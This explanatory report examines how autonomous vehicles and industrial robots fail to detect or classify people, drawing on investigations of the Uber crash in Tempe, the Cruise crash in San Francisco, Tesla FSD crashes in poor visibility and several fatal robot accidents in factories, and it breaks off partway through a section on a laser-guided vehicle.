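# When robots and self-driving vehicles mistake people for objects: the evidence on harm and safeguards

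## How a machine can fail to recognise a person

Self-driving cars, delivery robots, warehouse vehicles and factory arms are controlled by their own software, and most spend at least some time near people. Some have injured or killed people whom the software did not recognise as people. Accident investigators, regulators and manufacturers want to know how often that happens and what engineers can do about it. One proposed remedy is a conservative default, which makes the machine treat any object of uncertain class as a person until there is evidence that it isn't one.

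How often machines fail to recognise people depends on what counts as a failure. In one hypothetical accident, a car's cameras do not detect a pedestrian in dark clothing. In a second, a car tracks a pedestrian correctly from the first instant but has only five metres left in which to stop. In a third, a factory arm with no outward-facing sensors swings into a mechanic. A news report could describe all three by saying that the machine did not see the person, but better labelling of objects would not have prevented any of them.

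### From sensor signal to brakes

On the morning of 23 January 2026 a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California, and hurried across the road between two stopped vehicles. An empty driverless Waymo taxi was approaching in the opposite lane at 17 mph. It braked, hit her and stopped almost at once, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She reported minor injuries. The investigators had not determined a cause when they published the report in March.

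A Waymo taxi runs an automated driving system, software that does the whole driving task under set conditions. *To New Beginnings*, a survey of the field by Stratil, Fent and colleagues (2025), explains that such software is conventionally divided into sensing, perception, planning and control, the stages between a signal and the brakes. Waymo's arrangement may differ in detail.

The machine first senses its surroundings. Cameras record light, while radar and lidar send out radio waves and laser light and time the reflections. While a tall vehicle hides the child, none of these sensors detects her. The perception system consists of the sensors and the software that turns their signals into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels.

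Detection means registering that something is there, and classification means labelling it, for example as a pedestrian, vehicle or bicycle. Engineers often treat the two as one task (Stratil and colleagues define object detection as both locating and classifying), and one neural network commonly does both in a single pass. But a system can still detect something it can't reliably classify. When a girl's head and shoulders emerge from behind a bumper, for example, lidar can register a solid shape a little over a metre tall at the edge of the lane while the software has no reliable label for it.

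A self-driving car has to avoid solid objects whatever they are, but it also needs to classify them, partly because the law treats them differently. In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) found 39 categories of object in the German road traffic code, each with its own set of demands on the driver. For instance, a car must let pedestrians cross at a crossing but need not yield to wild animals. Some classification errors are also worse than others. Mistaking a tree for a pole may change nothing, but mistaking a person for a pole may be critical, and mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse.

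A single detection gives only an object's position. To estimate its speed, the software has to link detections from successive moments into a track, which records the object's past positions, or tracking history. The software then predicts the object's path from this history and the object's label, so a wrong label can also lead to a wrong prediction. The NTSB found that the software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 stopped using an object's tracking history whenever the label changed, so it predicted a relabelled person's path as if it had just detected them.

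The planner compares the predicted path with the car's own and changes speed or direction if the two cross. It can treat the label as certain or take its uncertainty into account. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, compared two designs in simulation, and the one that passed uncertainty to the planner generalised better to complex traffic scenes. This suggests that software loses useful information when it treats an uncertain label as certain.

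The last limit is braking distance. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, calculate that automatic emergency braking needs 22 metres at 30 km/h: 12 for braking on a slippery road, 4 for the distance the car covers during 0.4 seconds of processing, and 6 for a safety margin and the part of the car in front of its rear axle. On a dry road at 17 mph, braking and processing take about 7 metres in total, but even a car with perfect perception could not stop in time for a child who appears five metres ahead.

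Waymo describes the Santa Monica crash in much this way. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact. The NTSB confirms the approach speed and the braking but gives no impact speed, so that figure is so far only Waymo's claim.

### Missed people and false alarms

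A system misses a person, an error called a false negative, when it does not detect them or labels them as something else. A false positive, or false alarm, is a response to a person or hazard that is not there. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which analyses how perception errors lead to vehicle failures, links false negatives to vehicles that do not brake when they should and false positives to vehicles that brake unnecessarily.

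Counting a mislabelled person as missed matches the way researchers usually score detectors, even though the system registered something. Mori and colleagues note that the common measures count a detection as a match only if it has the right category.

Reducing missed people tends to increase false alarms, because a detector gives each candidate object a confidence score and keeps only those that score above a threshold. Suppose a pedestrian half hidden by a van scores 0.4 and a coat in a shop window scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 drops both, so the detector misses a person, while a threshold of 0.3 keeps both, so it raises a false alarm. No threshold keeps the pedestrian and drops the coat. The numbers in this table are invented, but they show the usual pattern for a detector processing street scenes that contain 200 people.

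| Confidence threshold | People missed, out of 200 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1,100 |

Moving down the table adds more and more false alarms for each extra person found, because the last few people look almost the same as the clutter. Unlike moving the threshold, using a better detector or adding a second kind of sensor can reduce both missed people and false alarms at once, by pulling the scores of people and clutter further apart.

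Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, took an off-the-shelf camera detector and set its threshold on clear daytime images so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects. With the same threshold, it missed 28 to 36% at night. Resetting the threshold to bring night-time misses back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. These results cover all kinds of road objects and come from one detector working on single images. A vehicle that combines several sensors over successive moments can discard many of those false alarms, so the figures are better evidence of the trade-off between misses and false alarms than of how any car on the road performs.

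False alarms carry risks of their own. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction through traffic and corrupted the information reaching its control software in about half of them. Hiding a real vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and adding a vehicle that did not exist multiplied them by 2.2. The simulations included no pedestrians and used a simple controller that picked gaps in traffic, so they don't show how the two errors would compare when a car must brake for people. Concern about false alarms can also shape a system's design. Uber told the NTSB that this concern was why its software delayed emergency braking for one second after detecting a hazard.

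Some missed detections are more serious than others. Feifel and colleagues argue that missing a pedestrian in a distant crowd is less serious than missing one directly in front of the car, and they show that the subset of images most researchers use for scoring can leave out these close pedestrians. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, weight an undetected object by whether a collision is likely and how badly it would hurt someone. A miss rate alone does not reflect these differences. Where to set the detection threshold depends on how serious a missed person is compared with a false alarm, which is a question for decision theory.

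### Five types of accident

Sorting crashes by the step that failed has a precedent in research on human drivers. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes an analysis of more than 5,000 police-reported crashes that separated errors of sensing, prediction, planning and execution from incapacitation. Errors of sensing and perceiving alone accounted for 23% of the crashes. For machines that hit people, a slightly different division is more useful:

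1. The machine never sensed the person.
2. The machine sensed the person but gave them another label.
3. The machine labelled the person correctly, then lost them or predicted a wrong path.
4. The machine recognised the person but could not or did not act in time.
5. The machine had no means of representing people at all.

"Never sensed" (type 1) includes a person outside the sensors' view. It also includes a person whose reflection reached the sensors but whom the software discarded as noise. In both cases, the object list has no entry where the person is standing.

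A wrong path (type 3) can occur even when the software has labelled the person correctly. For example, the software may stop tracking a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van, or predict that someone at the kerb will wait when they are about to step out.

If Waymo's account is right, the Santa Monica crash counts as a late response (type 4). The car may have had no way to stop once the child appeared. That still leaves open whether its planning should already have slowed it down, since it was driving beside a queue of cars outside a school.

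Machines with no representation of people (type 5) are mostly industrial robots. *Robot hazards* (2018) recounts the first death caused by an industrial robot, at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, in 1979. A robot arm struck Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker, and nothing in the installation could change the arm's behaviour when a human was present. It would be odd to say that the arm mistook Williams for an object, since it had no category for people or objects.

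A machine without such a category can still be safe. Many factory robots work behind fences, and the technical manual of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) describes proximity sensors that respond to any object within a set distance. Engineers can use these sensors for presence sensing, which slows or stops a machine when a person or anything else enters a zone, without trying to identify what entered.

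Only the wrong label (type 2) is misclassification in the strict sense, because a system must detect something before it can mislabel it. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) makes the same distinction formally, treating an object missing from the system's list and a listed object with the wrong class as separate errors. In the other types of failure, the machine never sensed the person, labelled them correctly but too late, labelled them correctly and then lost track of them, or has no categories at all.

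The type of failure matters because each safeguard works only on particular types. A conservative default, which makes the machine cautious when it is unsure what an object is, can't protect a person the machine never sensed. It also can't help when there is too little distance to stop, unless it would have made the machine slow down earlier. When the machine senses a person but mislabels them, the default applies if the software reports "unknown", but not if it reports "vehicle" with high confidence. Label-independent detection, which registers that a space is occupied without identifying what occupies it, could work in both cases, provided that the software also gets the object's position and movement right.

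Real accidents do not always involve just one type of failure. In the Tempe crash, the label, the predicted path and the delay before braking all played a part. Stratil and colleagues describe newer end-to-end systems, which companies including Wayve and NVIDIA are developing, that plan a path directly from raw sensor data. These systems do not produce an explicit list of objects, so investigators have no such record to show whether a person was mislabelled or left out.

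Accident investigations provide the strongest evidence of which type of failure occurred, because investigators can sometimes obtain the machine's logs, but they cannot show how common that type is. Counts and rates measure harm across a fleet or an industry but seldom show which step failed. Controlled tests can measure the effect of a single condition, such as darkness, but usually use dummies or recorded images instead of people at risk. Experiments on how humans and other animals recognise living things study animacy, the property of being, or looking like, a living thing that moves itself. They may suggest cues for a machine to use when a label is in doubt. Decision theory can show when caution is worthwhile, but the probability of each outcome and how bad it would be must come from other sources. Trials of safety architectures test whether a safeguard works in a particular machine and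 how many false alarms it produces. Safety standards set out what manufacturers must or should build but do not establish whether it works.

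## Investigations of road crashes

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the causes of individual crashes and makes recommendations, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and looks for defects across fleets. Companies also hire outside firms to investigate serious crashes. Investigators have explained two crashes in detail, one in Tempe and one in San Francisco, but have so far only partly explained a group of Tesla crashes in poor visibility.

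### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo hit and killed her. Uber had installed an experimental automated driving system in the car, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. Uber gave investigators the car's logs, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's output at intervals as short as a tenth of a second.

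The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and reported no faults on the trip. Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. On that road the car could have stopped in under a third of that distance. The software tracked her until the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian.

Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted where an object would go from its tracking history and a goal that depended on its label. The software generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict from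 their measured speed that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians. When the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's tracking history, including any known speed.

In simplified form, the logs run as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
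| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

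After each change of label, the software usually treated the woman as standing still. When a label lasted a little longer, the software combined her tracked movement with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, although she was walking across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer round her on the right, treating her as a fixed obstacle at the edge of its lane. Three tenths of a second later, the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

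Labelling the pedestrian correctly would have helped only if the label had lasted, because Uber's software discarded the tracking history of her movement whenever the label changed, a flaw the company has since corrected. The software also needed a label less than its design implied. Anything that moves steadily across a road at walking pace may meet an oncoming car, whether it is a person, a bicycle or a shopping trolley, and the car's sensors had more than five seconds to measure her movement.

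The NTSB is less clear about why the labels were wrong. Its description of the logs blames the missing crosswalk, since Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Its later analysis says the software could identify pedestrians but could not assign them the goal of crossing mid-block. If so, the missing crosswalk explains why the software predicted the wrong path, but not why it chose the wrong label. The bicycle beside the pedestrian may have confused the classifier, but this is only a guess.

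Uber's handling of "other" was nearly the reverse of a conservative default, because the software gave less attention to objects it could not identify than to those it could. But labelling unidentified objects "pedestrian" instead of "other" might not have prevented the crash. For much of the approach the software labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle, so the default would not have applied, and each change of label would still have erased the record of her movement. Even if it had labelled her a pedestrian, the software would not have assigned her a goal, because she was nowhere near a crosswalk. A conservative default could have worked here only if the software had also kept her tracking history when her label changed.

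### The last 1.2 seconds

When the software finally detected a collision course, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police tests showed that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road, so it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph. This left almost no margin for delay in the brakes. Even if it had braked at once, the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

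Uber capped automated braking at 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g, and limited how abruptly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software counted the situation as an emergency and withheld braking for one second. Uber called this pause "action suppression" and intended it to give the software time to check that the hazard was real and the human operator time to take over. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

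After the pause, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, because Uber had not programmed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

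The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off whenever the automated driving system was running, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The simulated car began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and missed her in 17 of the simulations, partly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensor performance, so the exact result warrants some caution. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, staged the same scenario on a closed course with a real Volvo and a dummy pushing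 a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

In Volvo's simulation, the factory system started to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered the emergency. Much of the difference in outcome therefore came from what each system did after it detected the hazard.

### The operator and the official cause

Uber's last safeguard was the person in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last downward glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

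The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The software's misclassification of the pedestrian is not part of the probable cause, but comes under a separate finding that Uber had not managed the risk of its software's known limits. If crashes were sorted by official cause, this one would be classified as driver distraction.

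The NTSB treated the distraction as more than one employee's lapse. It cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. It had already found inattention and over-reliance on driver assistance in crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. Uber's design relied on an operator to catch rare emergencies, which the research suggests people are likely to miss. About five months before the Tempe crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it seldom reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at its operators.

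The Tempe crash therefore involved a wrong label (type 2), a wrong predicted path (type 3) and a late, weak response (type 4). The prediction step did the most harm because it turned a doubtful label into a confident forecast that the pedestrian would stay out of the way.

### San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars started across the junction. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath.

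The Nissan's driver fled. Police cited both the driver and the pedestrian for violations but judged the driver "most at fault", according to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the inquiry that the law firm Quinn Emanuel carried out for Cruise. Cruise also hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and published Exponent's findings with commercially sensitive parts redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timings from both inquiries into one sequence and draws harsher conclusions than Cruise did.

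Unlike Uber's software, the Cruise system labelled the pedestrian correctly. It began tracking her 38 seconds before it hit her, and it correctly predicted that she would clear its lane before the car arrived. Based on that prediction, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking in front of it. Koopman argues that this may have broken California's traffic law, which requires drivers to take care and slow down as necessary when they approach someone in a crosswalk. The acceleration also left the car less time to react to anything unexpected.

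Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car's cameras had a full view of that first impact, but the car held its speed.

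About a second later the software lost track of her, and for the rest of the approach it identified her only intermittently. She landed in the car's lane about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car started to brake and steer only a quarter of a second before contact. Cruise wrote in its recall notice to regulators, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), that the car "braked aggressively but still made contact". According to the logs, it slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before contact and braked hard only afterwards.

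Cruise also maintained that the car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's calculation that the car could have stopped in time if it had commanded the brakes when she entered its lane. That calculation allows for delay in the brakes but not for the time the software takes to detect her and respond. With the 0.4 seconds of processing that Feifel and colleagues allow for emergency braking, the car would have covered half the available distance before it began to slow. So Cruise is probably right that no system could have avoided her by reacting only once she landed in the lane. Its claim is much weaker if the car should have reacted when a vehicle beside it hit her, which would have given it nearly four times as long. Exponent accepted that some human drivers would have braked or swerved at that point, but doubted that a reasonable driver would have avoided hitting her.

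### Why the car drove on

The dragging had a separate cause. After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car in place or made it pull over, depending partly on which side of the car had taken the impact. It inferred the side from the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. By then the woman was so close to the front of the car that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, and the tracked position was wrong. The software registered a side impact and made the car pull over.

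The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then moved off again and reached 7.7 mph. It was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but Cruise acknowledged that a map error kept the software from recognising this. A side camera recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because a wheel spun against her body and the software registered this as a vehicle fault. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

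Koopman points out that the car braked before the first impact because it had detected occupied space ahead and treated the unknown object as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. Cruise had therefore already built in a form of conservative default, based on detection that did not depend on the object's label. This default worked even after the pedestrian label had failed, though too late to do much good. It could not prevent the dragging, because the software located the woman beside the car when she was underneath it.

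The pullover was also meant to be a safety measure. Engineers call the state it aims for a minimal risk condition, and a car with a failing sensor may well be safer at the kerb than in a traffic lane. Koopman notes that, despite its name, the industry definition of this condition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the least dangerous option. After a collision, a car that has lost track of a pedestrian may do more harm by moving than by blocking the road.

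Koopman recommends that after a crash, a car should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone beneath it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff to look. In San Francisco, the remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. Driverless taxis that stopped in the road had repeatedly held up traffic and emergency crews in the city, and Koopman suspects that criticism of those incidents influenced the design. But a short delay is far less harmful than driving over someone. Exponent likewise concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

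When the Cruise car first hit the woman, it had lost track of her (type 3) and responded late (type 4). It then dragged her because the system had again lost track of her after earlier labelling her correctly (type 3). Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems to change how they responded to such collisions.

### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA's largest current inquiry of this kind concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Glare, fog or dust can obscure a camera's view, so Tesla added software to detect when this happens and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether that software works.

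The inquiry began in October 2024 with four reported crashes. When NHTSA completed the first stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that often comes before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, which is an estimate of how many have the system, not how many have failed. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

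These crashes offer only limited evidence about pedestrians. NHTSA reviewed Tesla's responses and found additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The fatal crash took place on 28 November 2023. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* identifies the person killed as a pedestrian, whereas NHTSA's two summaries do not identify the victim or describe what the cameras picked up. The published findings do not yet establish that glare strong enough to hide a car would also hide a person, but this is a reasonable worry, inferred from how cameras work and from a person's much smaller size.

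Tesla began developing an update to its warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a new way of processing camera signals that it says eliminates the effect of glare. In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence of how well this works and which cars have it. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. As of that letter, the investigation was still open and NHTSA had not concluded that the cars were defective.

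Uber's operator in Tempe knew that her job was to watch the road, but she looked away. In its letter, by contrast, NHTSA suspects that some of the Tesla drivers may not have known that the system could no longer detect hazards properly, or that they had to intervene. A driver who can see through the haze may have no reason to think that it has impaired the system.

The Tesla crashes were failures to sense an object (type 1) or to keep track of it (type 3). A conservative default cannot help with objects the system never sensed, so the equivalent precaution would be for the car to slow down or hand over control whenever its cameras became unreliable. The software would have to detect that its view was poor, and NHTSA doubts that it can.

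### From mechanism to frequency

Video of a crash can be misleading, and vehicle logs can help correct it. In the Tempe crash, the Uber car's logs showed that radar had registered the woman 3.6 seconds before she became visible in the video, where she emerges from darkness only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour also found it considerably brighter than in the recording. Without the logs, the crash might have been attributed to the car sensing her too late. The video of the San Francisco crash that Cruise showed to journalists ended at the moment of impact, so it left out the dragging.

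The Cruise crash also shows how much investigators depend on the company that owns the car. Koopman notes that Cruise's first report to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and California's motor vehicle department accused the company of not disclosing it at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise replied that it had played the full video at its briefings, or tried to, but had connection problems at some of them. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead, but it interviewed only people who worked for the company. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not vouch for its completeness. Koopman, who had no access to the raw logs, advised readers to assume that both inquiries presented Cruise as favourably as possible. The basic sequence of events is still credible, since much of it reflects badly on Cruise, but outsiders cannot check the parts that the company blacked out.

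Even a complete set of logs covers only one version of the software on one occasion. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. Over the previous 18 months, the company had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in automated mode. In 33 of them another vehicle had run into the Uber car, and in none had an Uber car hit a pedestrian. Yet operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing mid-block. The fatal crash alone does not establish whether the software relabelled many of these people in the same way, without consequence because they were further away or the operator took over, or whether it did so very rarely.

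Investigators are more likely to examine serious crashes than near misses, so investigated cases will overstate how often errors end in injury and understate how often errors occur. The count of nine Tesla crashes is also probably too low. The company told NHTSA that gaps in its data kept it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD switched on, and the agency believes that some went unreported as a result.

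Cruise searched its past driving data and ran extensive simulations to find out whether the San Francisco failure could happen again. This took about three weeks because, the company explained, the circumstances were so rare. Its recall report describes the danger as a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path.

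## Investigations of robot accidents at work and in public places

On 7 November 2023, an industrial robot crushed a man to death at a pepper-sorting plant in Goseong, a county in South Korea. News organisations around the world reported that the robot had mistaken him for a box, but a police official denied this within two days. Mistaking him for a box would have been a classification error, like the one Uber's software made with the pedestrian in Tempe. But if the robot had no way to represent people at all, it had no classifier to improve.

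Police and labour inspectors investigated several of the workplace accidents described here, looking for negligence and breaches of safety law as well as technical faults. None of the published accounts contains records comparable to the software logs from Tempe, so readers usually have to infer what the machine registered from what it did and what kind of machine it was.

### The pepper plant in Goseong

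A robotics company employee in his forties had come to check the sensors of a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. At about 7:45 p.m., the robot's arm seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, fatally injuring his head and chest. According to Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, police at first believed that the sensor had recognised him as a box. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* reports the same explanation from police, citing the Yonhap news agency, and adds that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned.

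On 9 November police gave a different account. The head of investigations at the local station said that the machine was not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence and simply moved boxes onto pallets. A second official, who spoke anonymously, said that its sensors were designed to identify boxes. Security footage indicated that the man had approached holding a box, and this had probably set off the arm. "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box," the official said, quoted in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). Kim adds in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, written for the Associated Press, that early evidence suggested human error was more likely than a fault in the machine, although police were still checking for defects.

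The second account is more credible because it draws on video, whereas reports of the first give only the police's belief as its basis. But the second account comes from an unnamed official describing a probable cause early in an investigation, and the outcome does not appear to have been widely reported.

In both accounts, a sensor meant to detect boxes started the arm while a man was within its reach. The signal was correct if the box in his hands triggered the sensor, and wrong if his body did. In either case, if police described the machine accurately, the robot had no way to represent people (type 5), so it could not have labelled him a person instead.

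Defaulting to caution when the sensor was uncertain would have helped little, since there is no uncertainty when a sensor correctly detects a box. A more selective sensor, such as one that checked an object's dimensions, might have rejected a man's body but would still have accepted the box he was carrying. The robot needed a separate way to detect that someone was within reach, or the technician needed a way to test the sensor with the arm unable to move.

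The first explanation has nevertheless lasted. *South Korea robot crushes man to death* (Sarkar, 2023), published by the Independent early on 9 November, says in its headline that the robot confused the man with a box of vegetables. A week later the trade publication Forkliftaction repeated this in *South Korean robot kills worker, report* (2023), citing the Independent. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, describes the death as a failure to tell the man from the boxes and files it under "lack of capability or robustness". A count of deaths from misclassification based on such entries would include this one, although police said misclassification was not the cause.

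### Sensors that start a machine

A similar death had already happened at a fertiliser factory in Western Australia. A machine operator entered the fenced area around a palletising robot while it was switched on and accidentally activated a light sensor. The robot's arm moved and trapped him against the steel rollers of the station where it picked up its loads. *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), from the state's safety regulator, WorkSafe, does not describe the robot as mistaking him for anything.

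WorkSafe focuses instead on the fence. After the robot went into service, someone added an unguarded gate, and a gap in the fence let people squeeze through without triggering a safety device. Once a person is inside such a fence, nothing protects them from the robot unless something else detects them.

In both palletiser accidents, the sensor was a production sensor, which starts the machine when it detects something at the pick-up point, where a load is expected. A protective presence sensor does the opposite and stops the machine when it detects someone. The two types may use similar hardware and produce the same signal, which indicates only that a space is occupied, so whether the signal protects or endangers a person depends on what the designer connected it to.

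This makes testing a production sensor particularly dangerous. A technician may have to put something in front of the sensor, which also signals the machine to move. The Korean case study *재해사례연구 기계분야* describes a worker who died in April 2002 after stepping between two presses to check a proximity switch. The robot that carried parts between the presses had stopped, but it moved without warning and struck his head. The study does not establish what restarted the robot, so his test may or may not have been the trigger. It attributes the accident to the power being on, the lack of a fence and of a gate that would stop the robot when opened, and the use of an unskilled worker for the job.

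### Restarting with someone inside

Almost three years after the death at the pepper plant, another robot killed a man in Goseong county. On 21 September 2026, two workers entered the area around a palletising robot to check a fault at a factory owned by Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the food company Ottogi. One came out and pressed the reset button, believing the other had left too. The robot started up and crushed the second man between its arm and a pallet. He died in hospital four days later. This account comes from the company's disclosure, as reported in NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026).

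*작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) gives a slightly different version. Staff had fixed the problem and told everyone to leave, but the man had stayed to tidy products on the pallet, and nobody noticed him before the restart. In both versions, people rather than a perception system failed to notice that he was there. The robot carried out a command based on their mistake, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it could check whether the area was empty.

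According to *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (최, 2026), the labour ministry found that nobody had used lockout and tagging. In this procedure, workers lock a machine's power off and attach a tag so that nobody else turns it back on. If the man had put his own lock on the power supply, his colleague's mistaken belief would not have led to harm. He may never have learned the procedure, since his regular job was driving a forklift. Investigators were still examining how he came to be working on the robot.

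Asia Business Daily mentions an earlier Korean death that was also caused by a colleague, who accidentally started a factory robot while a woman was cleaning it. In these accidents, the person had a reason to be close to the machine, and the usual separation between people and robots no longer applied. The same was true when an agency worker in Japan leaned between a transfer robot and a welding fixture to check the equipment in June 2025. The robot caught him, and he died the following January, according to 静岡労働局's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), a bulletin from the Shizuoka labour bureau. The bulletin does not explain why the robot moved, so the accident can't be assigned to a type.

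### The laser-guided vehicle

A machine can also restart without anyone pressing a button. In December 2015, a 45-year-old dock coordinator died in the warehouse of a water-bottling plant in Washington State. The plant moved its pallets with laser-guided vehicles, driverless forklifts that navigate by lasers and reflectors placed around the building. If a vehicle's safety sensors detected an object or worker in its path, the vehicle stopped and sounded an alarm until someone removed the obstacle.

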